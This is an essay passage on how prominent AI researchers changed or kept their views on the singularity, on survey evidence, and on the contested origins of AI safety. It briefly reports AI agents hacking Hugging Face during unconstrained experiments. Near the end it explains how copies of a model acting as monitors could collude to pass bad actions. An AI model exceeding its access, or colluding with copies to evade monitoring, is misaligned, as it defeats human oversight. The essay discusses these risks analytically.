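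## Other scientists who dismissed the singularity, and which of them changed

Between 2008 and 2017 Rodney Brooks pushed back his estimate of when human-level machines would arrive, while by 2023 Douglas Hofstadter had moved his much closer. Five other well-known researchers who doubted the singularity also diverged. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton became alarmed in 2023, François Chollet shortened his timetable, and Yann LeCun and Michael I. Jordan continued to dismiss the danger.

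### Bengio and the missing ingredient

Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Hinton and LeCun for their work on neural networks. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he recalled that for most of his career he had thought human-level AI was plausible but "decades to centuries away". The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened. He also assumed that human-level AI would work quite differently from the methods of the time, so nobody could yet design safety mechanisms for it. Brooks made similar arguments in 2014.

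Bengio had read Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019 and understood its argument that a superhuman machine might pursue aims its makers did not intend. He still believed that AI research was good for society, because he thought the danger would matter only in a distant future.

When OpenAI released ChatGPT, he looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it used language, which he had not expected. In his own papers he had argued that neural networks lacked some ingredient needed for deliberate reasoning. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, although he thought its makers had probably just used more computing power, longer training and more or better data. He had also spent over two years on his own method, which might close the remaining gap. He was now 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive in 5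 to 20 years, between 2028 and 2043.

After Bengio changed his estimate of when human-level AI would arrive, he read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He had expected a good outcome with some regulation, but now thought catastrophe was possible. He does not record an earlier opinion about rapid self-improvement, but Obsolete describes his later view that human-level systems could improve themselves and become, in effect, a new and more intelligent species.

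This history comes mostly from Bengio himself, after he had changed his mind, and people who change their minds may remember having been more complacent than they were. He writes that researchers want to think well of their work and so find comfort in reassuring arguments, and he admits that he had been "somehow looking the other way". He suspects that biases still affect his thinking. He favours precaution even if disaster is unlikely, and later told the podcaster Wiblin that a 1% chance of something going really badly wrong was unacceptable to him.

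### Hinton and LeCun

Hinton told *The New York Times* in May 2023 that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or more, but no longer did. Bengio repeats one of Hinton's arguments for expecting human-level machines to become superhuman almost automatically. Speech carries about 39 bits of information a second, while an ordinary data-centre link carries 100 gigabits, roughly 2.5 billion times as much. Identical copies of a program could therefore each learn something different and then share it all, which no group of people can do.

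LeCun had won the same award and seen the same systems, but he did not become alarmed. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. They said people have that drive because of evolution, and machines need not be given it. In June 2023 he told the BBC that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". He accepts that machines will eventually surpass people, so he disagrees with his fellow prizewinners mainly about what the outcome will be and whether people can control the machines. His argument is a good reply to stories about machines that crave power, but a weaker one to MIRI's pi-calculating machine, which would have no wish to dominate anyone.

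### Chollet's shorter timetable

François Chollet, who created Keras, a widely used program for building neural networks, published an essay against the intelligence explosion in November 2017. Crivello quotes its main points in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. Chollet argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because a brain is only one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He also argued that people's surroundings limit what they achieve more than their brains do, and that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in civilization. If this is right, a machine with a better brain could not design a much better successor on its own, just as no single person invented the computer. Chollet expected AI to add to human intelligence at a steady, linear pace, according to Mind Matters (2018).

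The essay is a strong objection to the idea of a single machine that improves itself in isolation. It is less convincing if a company runs thousands of copies of a machine, gives them the whole scientific literature and lets them build on one another's work. Such a group would have many of the advantages that Chollet credits to civilization. The copies would still have to wait for experiments and new computer chips, so the dependence on surroundings that Chollet describes could slow an intelligence explosion without preventing it.

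Chollet seems to have softened the essay's title. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) calls it "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", but Chollet's website lists it as "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion". MIRI also quotes his advice not to be "overly attached to your views", since some of them are probably wrong.

In August 2025 he said that he had cut his estimate for AGI from about ten years to about five, because models had begun to adapt to problems unlike those in their training. The estimate is hard to reconcile with his claim that general intelligence does not exist, unless "general" means only as flexible as a person. But it is consistent with his older argument against an intelligence explosion, since machines might match people in 2030 and then improve no faster than before. He was already worried about AI before he changed his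 estimate, and in March 2018 he published an essay urging developers not to use it to manipulate people.

### Jordan's science fiction

Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who taught at Berkeley and now works in Paris, has changed least. In 2019 he published two articles warning that the term "artificial intelligence" would lead people to expect the wrong things. In October 2026 he told the newspaper *Libération* that superintelligence was a science-fiction term, but he declined to call the concept absurd. *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026) reports the interview, which followed a young researcher's much-publicized resignation from Anthropic over the dangers of AI.

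Jordan described Hinton's argument as a series of steps: scientists have worked out how the brain learns, engineers can reproduce it in silicon, they can make any number of copies, and the copies can pool what they learn until their abilities grow exponentially. He found none of the steps credible. The first is doubtful, but the argument doesn't need it, because a machine could surpass people without working as a brain does. Engineers already copy models routinely, as the third step requires. The last step is the hardest to defend, because copies that share knowledge quickly will not necessarily improve exponentially if new knowledge becomes steadily harder to find.

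He focused more on people's motives. In his view, young employees resign to feel virtuous, and executives call for regulation to protect themselves from criticism. Some of this may be true, but a danger can be real even if a company exaggerates it for profit.

Jordan's remarks about an incident earlier that summer, in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, are more useful. He blamed experiments in which the company let agents act freely. He said chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how bad they could get. He meant this as a reason to worry about bad engineering instead of machines with minds of their own. But people could lose control of their machines this way if competition keeps companies from adopting good engineering.

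### Why famous converts cannot give a rate

Two of these five researchers became alarmed, but that doesn't show that two in five sceptics do. Reporters are much more likely to write about people who change their minds. If 50 out of 1,000 sceptical scientists became alarmed, and newspapers profiled half of those 50 but only 1% of the others, readers would see 25 profiles of converts and nine or ten of people who stayed sceptical. More than 70% of the scientists profiled would have changed their minds, although the true rate would be 5%.

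News reports can also make a change look more dramatic than it was. On 31 May 2023 a BBC headline described Bengio as feeling "lost" over his life's work. He replied that he had never said this. He had told the BBC that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built their careers on AI doing good. Jordan thought reporters could hardly ignore a story that every other reporter was covering. *Libération* covered his own opinion, which had not changed, because other people's alarm had made the subject news.

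Large petitions have a similar problem. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that automated AI research might advance too fast for people to understand or control. The number of signatures shows that the worry is common inside these companies, but the signatories chose themselves, and some may have held the same view for years. That November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Only repeated surveys with the same questions could show whether researchers have changed their views.

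### What large groups of researchers expected

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a poll from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by some date between 2040 and 2050. But Toby Walsh pointed out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only 29 of the 170 respondents were among the hundred most-cited authors in AI. The largest group, 72 people, had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence. They were the most likely to reply, and had presumably chosen the field because they thought such machines were feasible.

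Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts began a better series of surveys in 2016, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Her team writes to researchers who have published at leading AI conferences and keeps the questions almost identical each time. It asks about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and separately about machines that can do every job better and more cheaply. The table gives the years by which respondents, as a group, saw a 50% chance of each. The figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

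| Year of survey | Respondents | Every task | Every job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for every task moved by one year over six years, then by thirteen years in a little over a year. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. The 2023 survey also covered six publications instead of two, but respondents from the new ones gave similar answers, so the wider sample does not explain the shift.

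The dates themselves are unreliable. A job is made of tasks, so the dates in the two columns should be close together, but they are about seventy years apart. The dates also depend on how the question was asked. In 2023, people asked for the year by which they saw a 50% chance of human-level machines put them 17 years away, while people asked for the probability by fixed years put them 34 years away. The team used both forms of the question in every survey, so a change between surveys is better evidence than any single date.

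Respondents changed much less on the other claims. Grace and colleagues asked whether machines that did nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was "even chance" in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The median probability that machines would become vastly better than people within two years of reaching human level stayed at 10%, and the probability within thirty years rose only from 50% to 60%. The median probability of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5% in both 2016 and 2023. As a group, AI researchers brought the date forward but hardly changed their minds about an intelligence explosion or its dangers. Hofstadter's main change was also about timing, though he brought his date forward by centuries.

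Only 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 replied, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to doubt that this explains the 5% median. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and respondents who had barely thought about the effects of superhuman machines gave the same median as everyone else. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

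These surveys mostly reached different people each time, so the median could move because newcomers disagreed with older researchers, even if no individual changed their mind. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that when another team contacted some of the 2016 respondents again in 2019, their combined forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was small and the difference was not statistically significant, but the result gives no sign that these researchers were becoming more alarmed before ChatGPT.

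The best evidence about individuals comes from a panel that answers repeated surveys. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, its members forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and practised forecasters answered both times. About three quarters stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% (roughly 40 people) raised it by more than a point and 11% (roughly 29) lowered it by more than a point. Newspapers have hardly covered the people who lowered their forecasts. The question was about importance, so people could raise their scores without becoming afraid of AI. The nine months between surveys are also short compared with the decades over which Brooks and Hofstadter changed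 their views.

### Who underestimated AI

People may keep an opinion because the evidence supports it or because they have missed how fast things are changing. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

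AI has advanced in mathematics faster than most forecasters expected. In the latest survey by Grace's team, conducted in December 2024 with more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Millennium problem on the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He had also forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September.

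Todd attributes some of his errors to how he read test scores. On such tests, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects equal progress to add equal percentage points will see the early rise as tiny and dismiss a new ability just before it becomes obvious. Todd also didn't know in early 2025 whether a recent speed-up would last, and he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one.

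Todd was grading a debate he had taken part in, having argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. But he published his own misses, and most of the results are easy to check. His scoring mainly covers mathematics, programming and company revenue, and it does not contradict Brooks's record on robots. Todd and most other forecasters were also right that AI would not yet greatly affect employment or economic growth. In spring 2026, a few months before OpenAI's announcement, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrived this century.

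## What these changes of mind show about the origins of AI safety

Defenders of AI safety often cite converts such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Douglas Hofstadter to show that fear of advanced AI is part of mainstream science. Critics answer that the field grew out of a subculture of futurists. Both could be right, since a field that began among futurists can later win over mainstream scientists.

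### Two histories of the field

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) summarizes the mainstream history. It begins with the novelists Samuel Butler and Karel Čapek, who wrote about the threat from machines in 1863 and 1920. In 1951 Alan Turing warned that machines might take control. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, worried whether "the purpose put into the machine" would be what people really wanted. I. J. Good added the danger that machines would improve themselves until people lost control of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom appear in this history only in this century.

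The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres give a different account in a 2024 paper, which Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. They argue that the drive to build AGI comes from the ideas of seven overlapping movements, and through them from the eugenics of the early twentieth century. TESCREAL is their acronym for these movements. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings radically, and the Extropians were an organized group of transhumanists in the 1990s. Singularitarians expect an intelligence explosion, and cosmists hope to spread through the universe and re-engineer it. Rationalists try to improve their reasoning, effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with the money and time they have, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future.

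Torres, a former longtermist, explained the reasoning at a public event transcribed in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. Early eugenicists wanted to improve humanity by influencing who had children. Some later asked why people should stop at perfecting humans when they might create a superior species. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI later offered faster ways to do this. Torres and Gebru needed an acronym because the same people belonged to several of the movements. Bostrom, for example, took part in the Extropian movement, helped to found longtermism and ran an institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

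Gebru and Torres mainly attack the effort to build AGI, but they include AI safety because they think it has the same goal. Torres says that people who fear AGI and people who want to build it sooner imagine much the same future, in which digital minds colonize space, but disagree about how likely AGI is to kill everyone first.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, had earlier argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and others described this future in the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which a troubled world gives way to a perfect one and the faithful receive new bodies. Geraci wrote more about promises of salvation than warnings of disaster, so his book is more relevant to Kurzweil than to AI safety.

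The two histories conflict in one sentence of *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, 2026). Cal Newport, a computer scientist, dismisses the idea that AI will program better versions of itself as a trope that "Silicon Valley futurists" have peddled since the 1960s. He links the words "since the 1960s" to Good's 1965 paper. But Good was a British statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, and the name "Silicon Valley" did not appear in print until 1971. Newport is right that futurists spread the idea, but the paper he links to shows that they did not invent it.

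Good, a statistician, had the idea of an intelligence explosion, and futurists kept it in circulation while most AI researchers ignored it. Vernor Vinge quoted Good's argument in his 1993 essay on the singularity. Bailey reported that at the 2007 Singularity Summit, Yudkowsky named Good as the idea's modern originator. A notice for that summit on the technology site Slashdot, runamock's *Smarter-than-Human Intelligence & The Singularity Summit*, also used Good's definition to explain the meeting's subject.

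The futurists also founded the early organizations. The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, began with aims beyond safety. In April 2006 a reader of the Fight Aging! blog post *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* pointed out that the institute's stated purpose on its website was "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity". The same passage mentioned protecting the singularity's integrity, so it showed some concern for safety too. Tyler Emerson, who ran the institute, replied that parts of the site were four or five years old and that the institute's aim was to find out whether anyone could build a reliably friendly AI and, if so, to build one. This is strong evidence for the critics' history, because it shows that people who wanted a singularity later wanted to make one safe.

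Researchers in the field have often described its origins this way. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the doctoral thesis of Jan Leike, who later led safety research at OpenAI, credits Yudkowsky and especially Bostrom with bringing long-term worries about AI into the mainstream media. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) says that AI safety originates with the same two men. It adds that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper mostly by researchers at Google and OpenAI, turned their philosophical concerns into a technical programme. That paper listed five problems, including how to stop a system from earning its reward by cheating and how to supervise it on tasks that people cannot easily check.

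*Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) gives the spread of machine learning into critical infrastructure as a second motive for AI safety, besides the singularity. An engineer can want a power grid's software to cope with unfamiliar conditions without having an opinion about superintelligence. Some of what people now call AI safety therefore comes from ordinary engineering and does not appear in the history of either Brooks's or Hofstadter's views.

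The line between mainstream scientists and futurists is also less clear than either side needs it to be. When Turing said in 1951 that machines might take control, he referred his audience to *Erewhon*, Butler's satirical novel. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was the first head of UNESCO and later president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Eugenics had been respectable science when he was young. If Gebru and Torres are right, part of AI safety goes back to the scientific establishment of an earlier generation and to eugenics, one of its worst mistakes.

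### What a late convert can show

A scientist can be connected with a field in at least three ways. Ideas may pass between them in either direction. They may share people and institutions, such as teachers, employers, funders and conferences. Or the scientist may come to agree with the field after others have built it. Only the first two kinds of connection are part of the field's lineage.

Hofstadter's alarm in 2023 came too late to have helped start AI safety as a field. The Singularity Institute was by then more than twenty years old, and Good's paper was nearly sixty. Bengio and Hinton also became safety advocates after the field began, though both helped to invent the technology it now studies. Converts can still shape what the field does next, by founding an institute or training students.

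Later agreement may still be good evidence that the field is right. This evidence is strongest when people reach the view independently, which Hofstadter did only in part.

### What Hofstadter and Brooks took from the futurists

Hofstadter's Stanford symposium of 2000 and his essay about Moravec's mind children show that he had known the futurists' ideas for thirty years when he announced his fear. So he did not arrive independently at the idea that machines might replace people.

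The futurists knew about him too. Natasha Vita-More, a leading transhumanist, advertised the symposium on the Extropians' mailing list, and Jones (2000), in *Kurzweil/Moravec Symposium*, replied that he might drive up from the Mojave Desert for it. Christine Peterson, who ran the Foresight Institute, a group that promotes nanotechnology, forwarded the announcement to friends and, in the copy that Engelbart passed on, asked them to help keep the tone friendly. Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* later called the symposium the best academic debate on machine intelligence in years. Yet its sponsors included Stanford's departments of computer science and philosophy.

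Hofstadter took the scenario from other people, but much of the evidence that persuaded him was his own. He played the computer's mazurka at his piano, and he judged language models by a theory of analogy he had developed over decades. He had also asked in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* whether programs could become superintelligent, nine years before Moravec published *Mind Children*. His agreement is therefore stronger evidence for the scenario than that of somebody who has only read Bostrom, but weaker than that of somebody who reached the same fear independently.

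Hofstadter's agreement also covers only part of the case for AI safety, because he has said very little about the field's main question, whether people can control advanced machines.

Rodney Brooks had been much closer to Moravec. They were friends at Stanford in the late 1970s, and Moravec's book *Robot* (1998) includes a picture of the laboratory's robot cart that was made partly from photographs Brooks supplied. The cart had to stop and take pictures before it planned each move. According to MIT Technology Review, Brooks was still pursuing roughly similar methods in 1984, shortly before he gave them up for his layered robots.

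Brooks likewise agreed with Moravec that machines could think but rejected his conclusion that robots would succeed people. Moravec may have influenced which questions Brooks asked without determining his answers.

Brooks's case shows that knowing a futurist well is not enough to make a scientist fear a takeover, but it does not show that such friendships have no effect. If eight of every ten people who spent years around Moravec came to share his forecasts, his influence would be large, and Brooks would be one of the other two. Brooks's position in the establishment did not determine his views either. He was head of MIT's AI laboratory when he forecast implants for schoolchildren, at about the time that Hofstadter, an outsider to the field, was asking for better evidence.

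### The summits as meeting places

Both men also spoke at the early Singularity Summits, Hofstadter in 2006 and Brooks in 2007. Emerson wrote to Fight Aging! to correct its account of the first summit, saying that Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program had organized it, though people often describe the summits as the Singularity Institute's events. The institute, which later became an AI safety organization, co-sponsored the meeting with Kurzweil's website and the Stanford Transhumanist Association, a student group. Emerson also mentioned that the investor Peter Thiel had become involved partly because Yudkowsky's work impressed him.

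The institute organised the second summit itself, in San Francisco. Corwin, who attended, found it very "academic". Brooks gave the opening talk, and Yudkowsky spoke next and explained three schools of thought about the singularity. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, questioned whether progress was really accelerating. He pointed out that world output had grown at a fairly steady 1.6% a year for a century and that life expectancy wasn't accelerating either. Kurzweil, who joined by video, replied that he was talking mainly about information technology.

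The most influential talk for AI safety may have come on the second day. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist who had taught at the University of Illinois, set out to describe the "nature" of self-improving AI, as people speak of human nature. He argued that such a system would have four drives whatever its goal: to use its resources efficiently, protect itself, acquire more resources and look for new ways to reach the goal. Somebody who wants only to win at chess has a reason to stay alive and to buy a faster computer, and the same reasoning applies to a machine. The Singularity Institute, by then renamed MIRI, used a version of this argument in 2014 in its example of the pi-calculating machine.

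Norvig also co-wrote *AI: A Modern Approach* with Stuart Russell, the textbook in which James Somers found no mention of Hofstadter. Its third edition, published two years after the summit, discusses both Omohundro's argument and Yudkowsky's work on friendly AI. The timing does not prove that Norvig learned of them in San Francisco, since Russell had his own interest in the subject. But it shows that an argument made at a futurist summit could appear in the standard textbook of a mainstream science within two years.

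Brooks and Hofstadter helped the organizers by speaking at a summit, though doing so did not make either man a member of the movement. The Slashdot notice called Kurzweil and Brooks "brilliant technologists", so Brooks, who would later ridicule fears of a takeover, helped draw an audience for Yudkowsky. Shared stages are evidence of contact between two communities, but weak evidence of what any speaker believed.

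### What AI safety took from Hofstadter

Hofstadter influenced AI safety long before he agreed with it, mainly through his readers. Melanie Mitchell was teaching mathematics at a school in New York when she read *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and decided to study AI with him. Some of the Google engineers who heard him speak in 2014 had also gone into AI because of the book. Yudkowsky once listed it as the most awesome book he had ever read. Aaronson, who spent two years working on AI safety at OpenAI, also read it when he was young, though he now thinks its central lesson about intelligence was wrong.

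Hofstadter's most specific contribution is an idea he called superrationality. In 1983 he discussed the prisoner's dilemma in his *Scientific American* column. In this game, two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. In his version, each player gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other gets nothing.

Game theorists usually recommend defecting. If the other player cooperates, a defector gets $5 instead of $3, and if the other player defects, a defector gets $1 instead of nothing. But two players who both follow this advice end up with $1 each when they could have had $3. Hofstadter argued that two equally rational players with the same problem must reach the same answer. If so, they can only get $3 each or $1 each, and a superrational player cooperates because both prefer $3.

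He tried this out on twenty friends, each of whom made one choice that would count against all nineteen others. Six cooperated and fourteen defected, so each cooperator earned 5 × $3 = $15 and each defector earned 6 × $5 + 13 × $1 = $43. The defectors earned more than the cooperators, but less than the 19 × $3 = $57 each would have earned if everyone had cooperated.

The players do not have to be identical for the argument to have some force. Suppose there is a probability *p* that the other player will make the same choice as you. You can expect 3*p* dollars if you cooperate, and *p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p* dollars if you defect. Cooperating is better when

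3*p* > 5 − 4*p*, or *p* > 5/7,

which is about 71%. Many decision theorists reject this calculation because your choice does not cause the other player's. By the time you choose, they say, the other player has either cooperated or not, and you will get more by defecting in both cases. Others reply that a person who reasons this way can predict that a similar opponent will do the same, and will walk away with $1.

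This is mostly a philosophical puzzle for human players, because no two people reason exactly alike, but two copies of a computer program do if they receive the same input and involve no randomness. In 2017, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI proposed a rule for such cases called functional decision theory. An agent that follows this rule chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere the procedure runs, so it cooperates with an exact copy of itself. Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) takes the word "superrationality" from Hofstadter and applies his argument to agents who could never meet because they live in distant parts of a very large universe.

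*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and four colleagues, deals with programs that are not copies but can read each other's code. Suppose each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. The two programs might seem to be deadlocked, because each needs a proof about the other. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb, closely related to Gödel's, shows that they are not:

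1. Löb proved that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself.
2. Take the statement "both programs cooperate". If it is provable, each program will find the proof and cooperate, so the statement will be true.
3. The system can carry out the reasoning in step 2, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both programs cooperate.
4. Each program finds that proof, and both cooperate.

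*Gödel, Escher, Bach* made this kind of self-reference famous, but Hofstadter was not necessarily the source, because anyone can learn Löb's theorem from a logic textbook. Oesterheld's paper is better evidence of Hofstadter's influence because it credits him by name, although philosophers had made similar arguments from symmetry before 1983. Hofstadter influenced only one branch of AI safety here, and most researchers who train and test language models never use that branch's work.

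Superrationality could matter in practice, because a company may use one copy of a model to check another copy's work. If the copies reason alike, the checker might let a bad action pass because it predicts that the other copy would do the same for it. The two could cooperate this way without communicating. Hofstadter had seen superrationality as a hopeful idea about how people could avoid disasters such as nuclear war, but this kind of cooperation between copies of a model would be dangerous.

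Hofstadter published this work forty years before he told the public that AI terrified him, when he thought human-level machines were very far away. His place in the history of AI safety therefore rests on work he did as a sceptic and does not depend on his later change of mind.

### Two students of the same teacher

Two of Hofstadter's students, David Chalmers and Melanie Mitchell, disagree with each other about the singularity, which shows that students do not reliably adopt their teacher's views. Chalmers, a philosopher best known for arguing that science has yet to explain why there is any conscious experience, completed his doctorate with Hofstadter at Indiana in 1993. They remain on good terms, and Chalmers presented him with an award in New York in June 2025, according to Horgan. Mitchell worked with Hofstadter on Copycat, a program that solves letter puzzles by analogy.

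Chalmers took the singularity seriously in print long before his teacher, Hofstadter, publicly expressed alarm about it. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), he turned Good's argument into explicit premises. The first is that human-level AI will exist within centuries, unless something such as a catastrophe or a deliberate ban prevents it. The next is that AI more intelligent than any person will follow within decades. The last is that, within decades of that, there will be AI as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse.

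Chalmers thought the argument depended on how people build the first human-level machine. Parents can produce a child as intelligent as themselves, but they cannot produce a cleverer one just by trying harder. If engineers make AI by copying a brain they don't understand, they may be stuck at human level in the same way. If they use a method they can keep improving, the machines can improve it too. This reasoning does not depend on strange loops or on whether the machines would be conscious, a question on which Chalmers and Hofstadter disagree.

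Mitchell remains sceptical in 2026. In an interview with Riley (2026), *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, she complained that famous people describe AI systems as sentient, devious and scheming, and that politicians are making policy on that basis. She thought science fiction had led people to take extreme scenarios more seriously than they perhaps should. She still holds, as her teacher Hofstadter does, that analogy is essential for dealing with new situations. But she does not think large language models can yet make analogies in the way people do, whereas Hofstadter thinks they now do it all the time.

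Their disagreement may partly reflect how hard it is to test AI. Mitchell argues that AI is a kind of "alien intelligence" and that researchers lack good ways to measure it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She wants them to borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, subjects they also cannot question directly. Hofstadter has relied mainly on his own impressions of what chatbots write.

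Mitchell's worries about AI come from a third source, which both of the usual histories leave out. She told Riley that Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote Eliza, had foreseen many of today's problems in the 1960s and 1970s. He feared that people would trust machines too much, hand over decisions to them and stop thinking for themselves. Hofstadter's complaints about the Eliza effect and about students who rely on chatbots belong to this tradition. Whether AI safety has a mainstream origin therefore depends partly on whether the term covers worries like these or only fears of a takeover.

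### Do a field's origins matter?

An argument is no weaker because disreputable people accept it. If a machine that can design machines would set off an intelligence explosion, that would be true whether Good was a statistician or a pulp novelist. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan makes the related complaint that Torres treats anyone who accepts one idea in the bundle as if they accepted all of them. Brennan thinks the label is useful for pointing out assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share without noticing, such as the belief that the future will soon become very strange. But an effective altruist can worry about advanced AI without wanting to become posthuman. Brennan argues that Torres and the longtermists really disagree about the factual question of whether AI could drive people extinct within a few decades.

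Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on history. In their paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they say that engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose but cannot properly test one as undefined as AGI. Engineers can check that a bridge holds its maximum load, but nobody can list everything that a general intelligence might do. Many of the AI safety researchers whom Gebru and Torres criticize would agree, and some want companies to stop building such systems for that reason.

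A person's past forecasts are also fair evidence, whatever movement the person belongs to. In *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres (2025) recalls that Yudkowsky declared in 1996 that the singularity would come in 2021, and later expected nanotechnology to kill everyone by 2010. Those failures are a good reason to distrust his dates. But in 1965 Good thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not before 2000. Both histories therefore begin with people who expected superhuman AI too soon, and tracing AI safety to a respected figure does not help predict when it will arrive.

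Origins matter most when people appeal to a consensus. Suppose that a scientist is twice as likely to be alarmed if AI is dangerous as if it is not. Five scientists who reached that view separately would multiply the odds of danger by

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32.

If four of them were repeating the first, the odds would only double. Real scientists are partly independent. Hofstadter had read Moravec, and Bengio had read Russell's book before he became alarmed, but each also saw machines do things he had not expected. Their agreement is therefore stronger evidence than one opinion, but weaker than several independent ones.

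Money and hiring can also produce agreement. Gebru said at the Truthdig event that AI researchers used to laugh at people who talked about saving the world from superintelligence, and could easily avoid them. She thought avoiding them had become impossible because they now supplied so much of the funding, including hundreds of millions of dollars for Anthropic. If people who reject the danger are less likely to get jobs studying it, agreement among those who have the jobs is weak evidence that the danger is real. The opinions of outsiders such as Hofstadter are more useful in this respect. He had no job at stake, and he had spent his life hoping that the human mind was too deep for machines to match.

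A field's history may also influence which harms it studies. *Whose Safety?* (2026) builds on Gebru and Torres to argue that AI companies' safety rules leave out harms to Black people. Under these rules, a company must act when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability on a set list, so a harm that isn't listed never obliges it to act. The paper could be right about this even if every listed danger is real. Newport likewise thinks that belief in superintelligence makes companies careless about smaller harms, and he blames it for the OpenAI experiments that led to the Hugging Face hack. He acknowledges that OpenAI may also have wanted a good test result before selling shares. A company with no interest in the singularity could have had the same motive.

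Sceptics need to make the same allowance for shared origins. Newport earned his doctorate in the MIT laboratory that Brooks had directed until 2007. This doesn't show that Newport got his doubts from Brooks, but their views shouldn't be counted as wholly independent.

Brooks has made this kind of argument about his own profession. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that modern neuroscience, AI and the study of artificial life all took shape between 1945 and 1965, with many people working in more than one of them. All three adopted computation as their main metaphor, and much of this went back to the neuroscientist Warren McCulloch and his circle at MIT. When Brooks suggests that the brain may do something other than compute, people tell him that of course it computes, and he thinks they are repeating a choice that a small group made decades ago. If he is right, the fact that three fields agree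 is little more evidence that the brain computes than if only one field held that view. He would still need separate evidence that the choice was mistaken.
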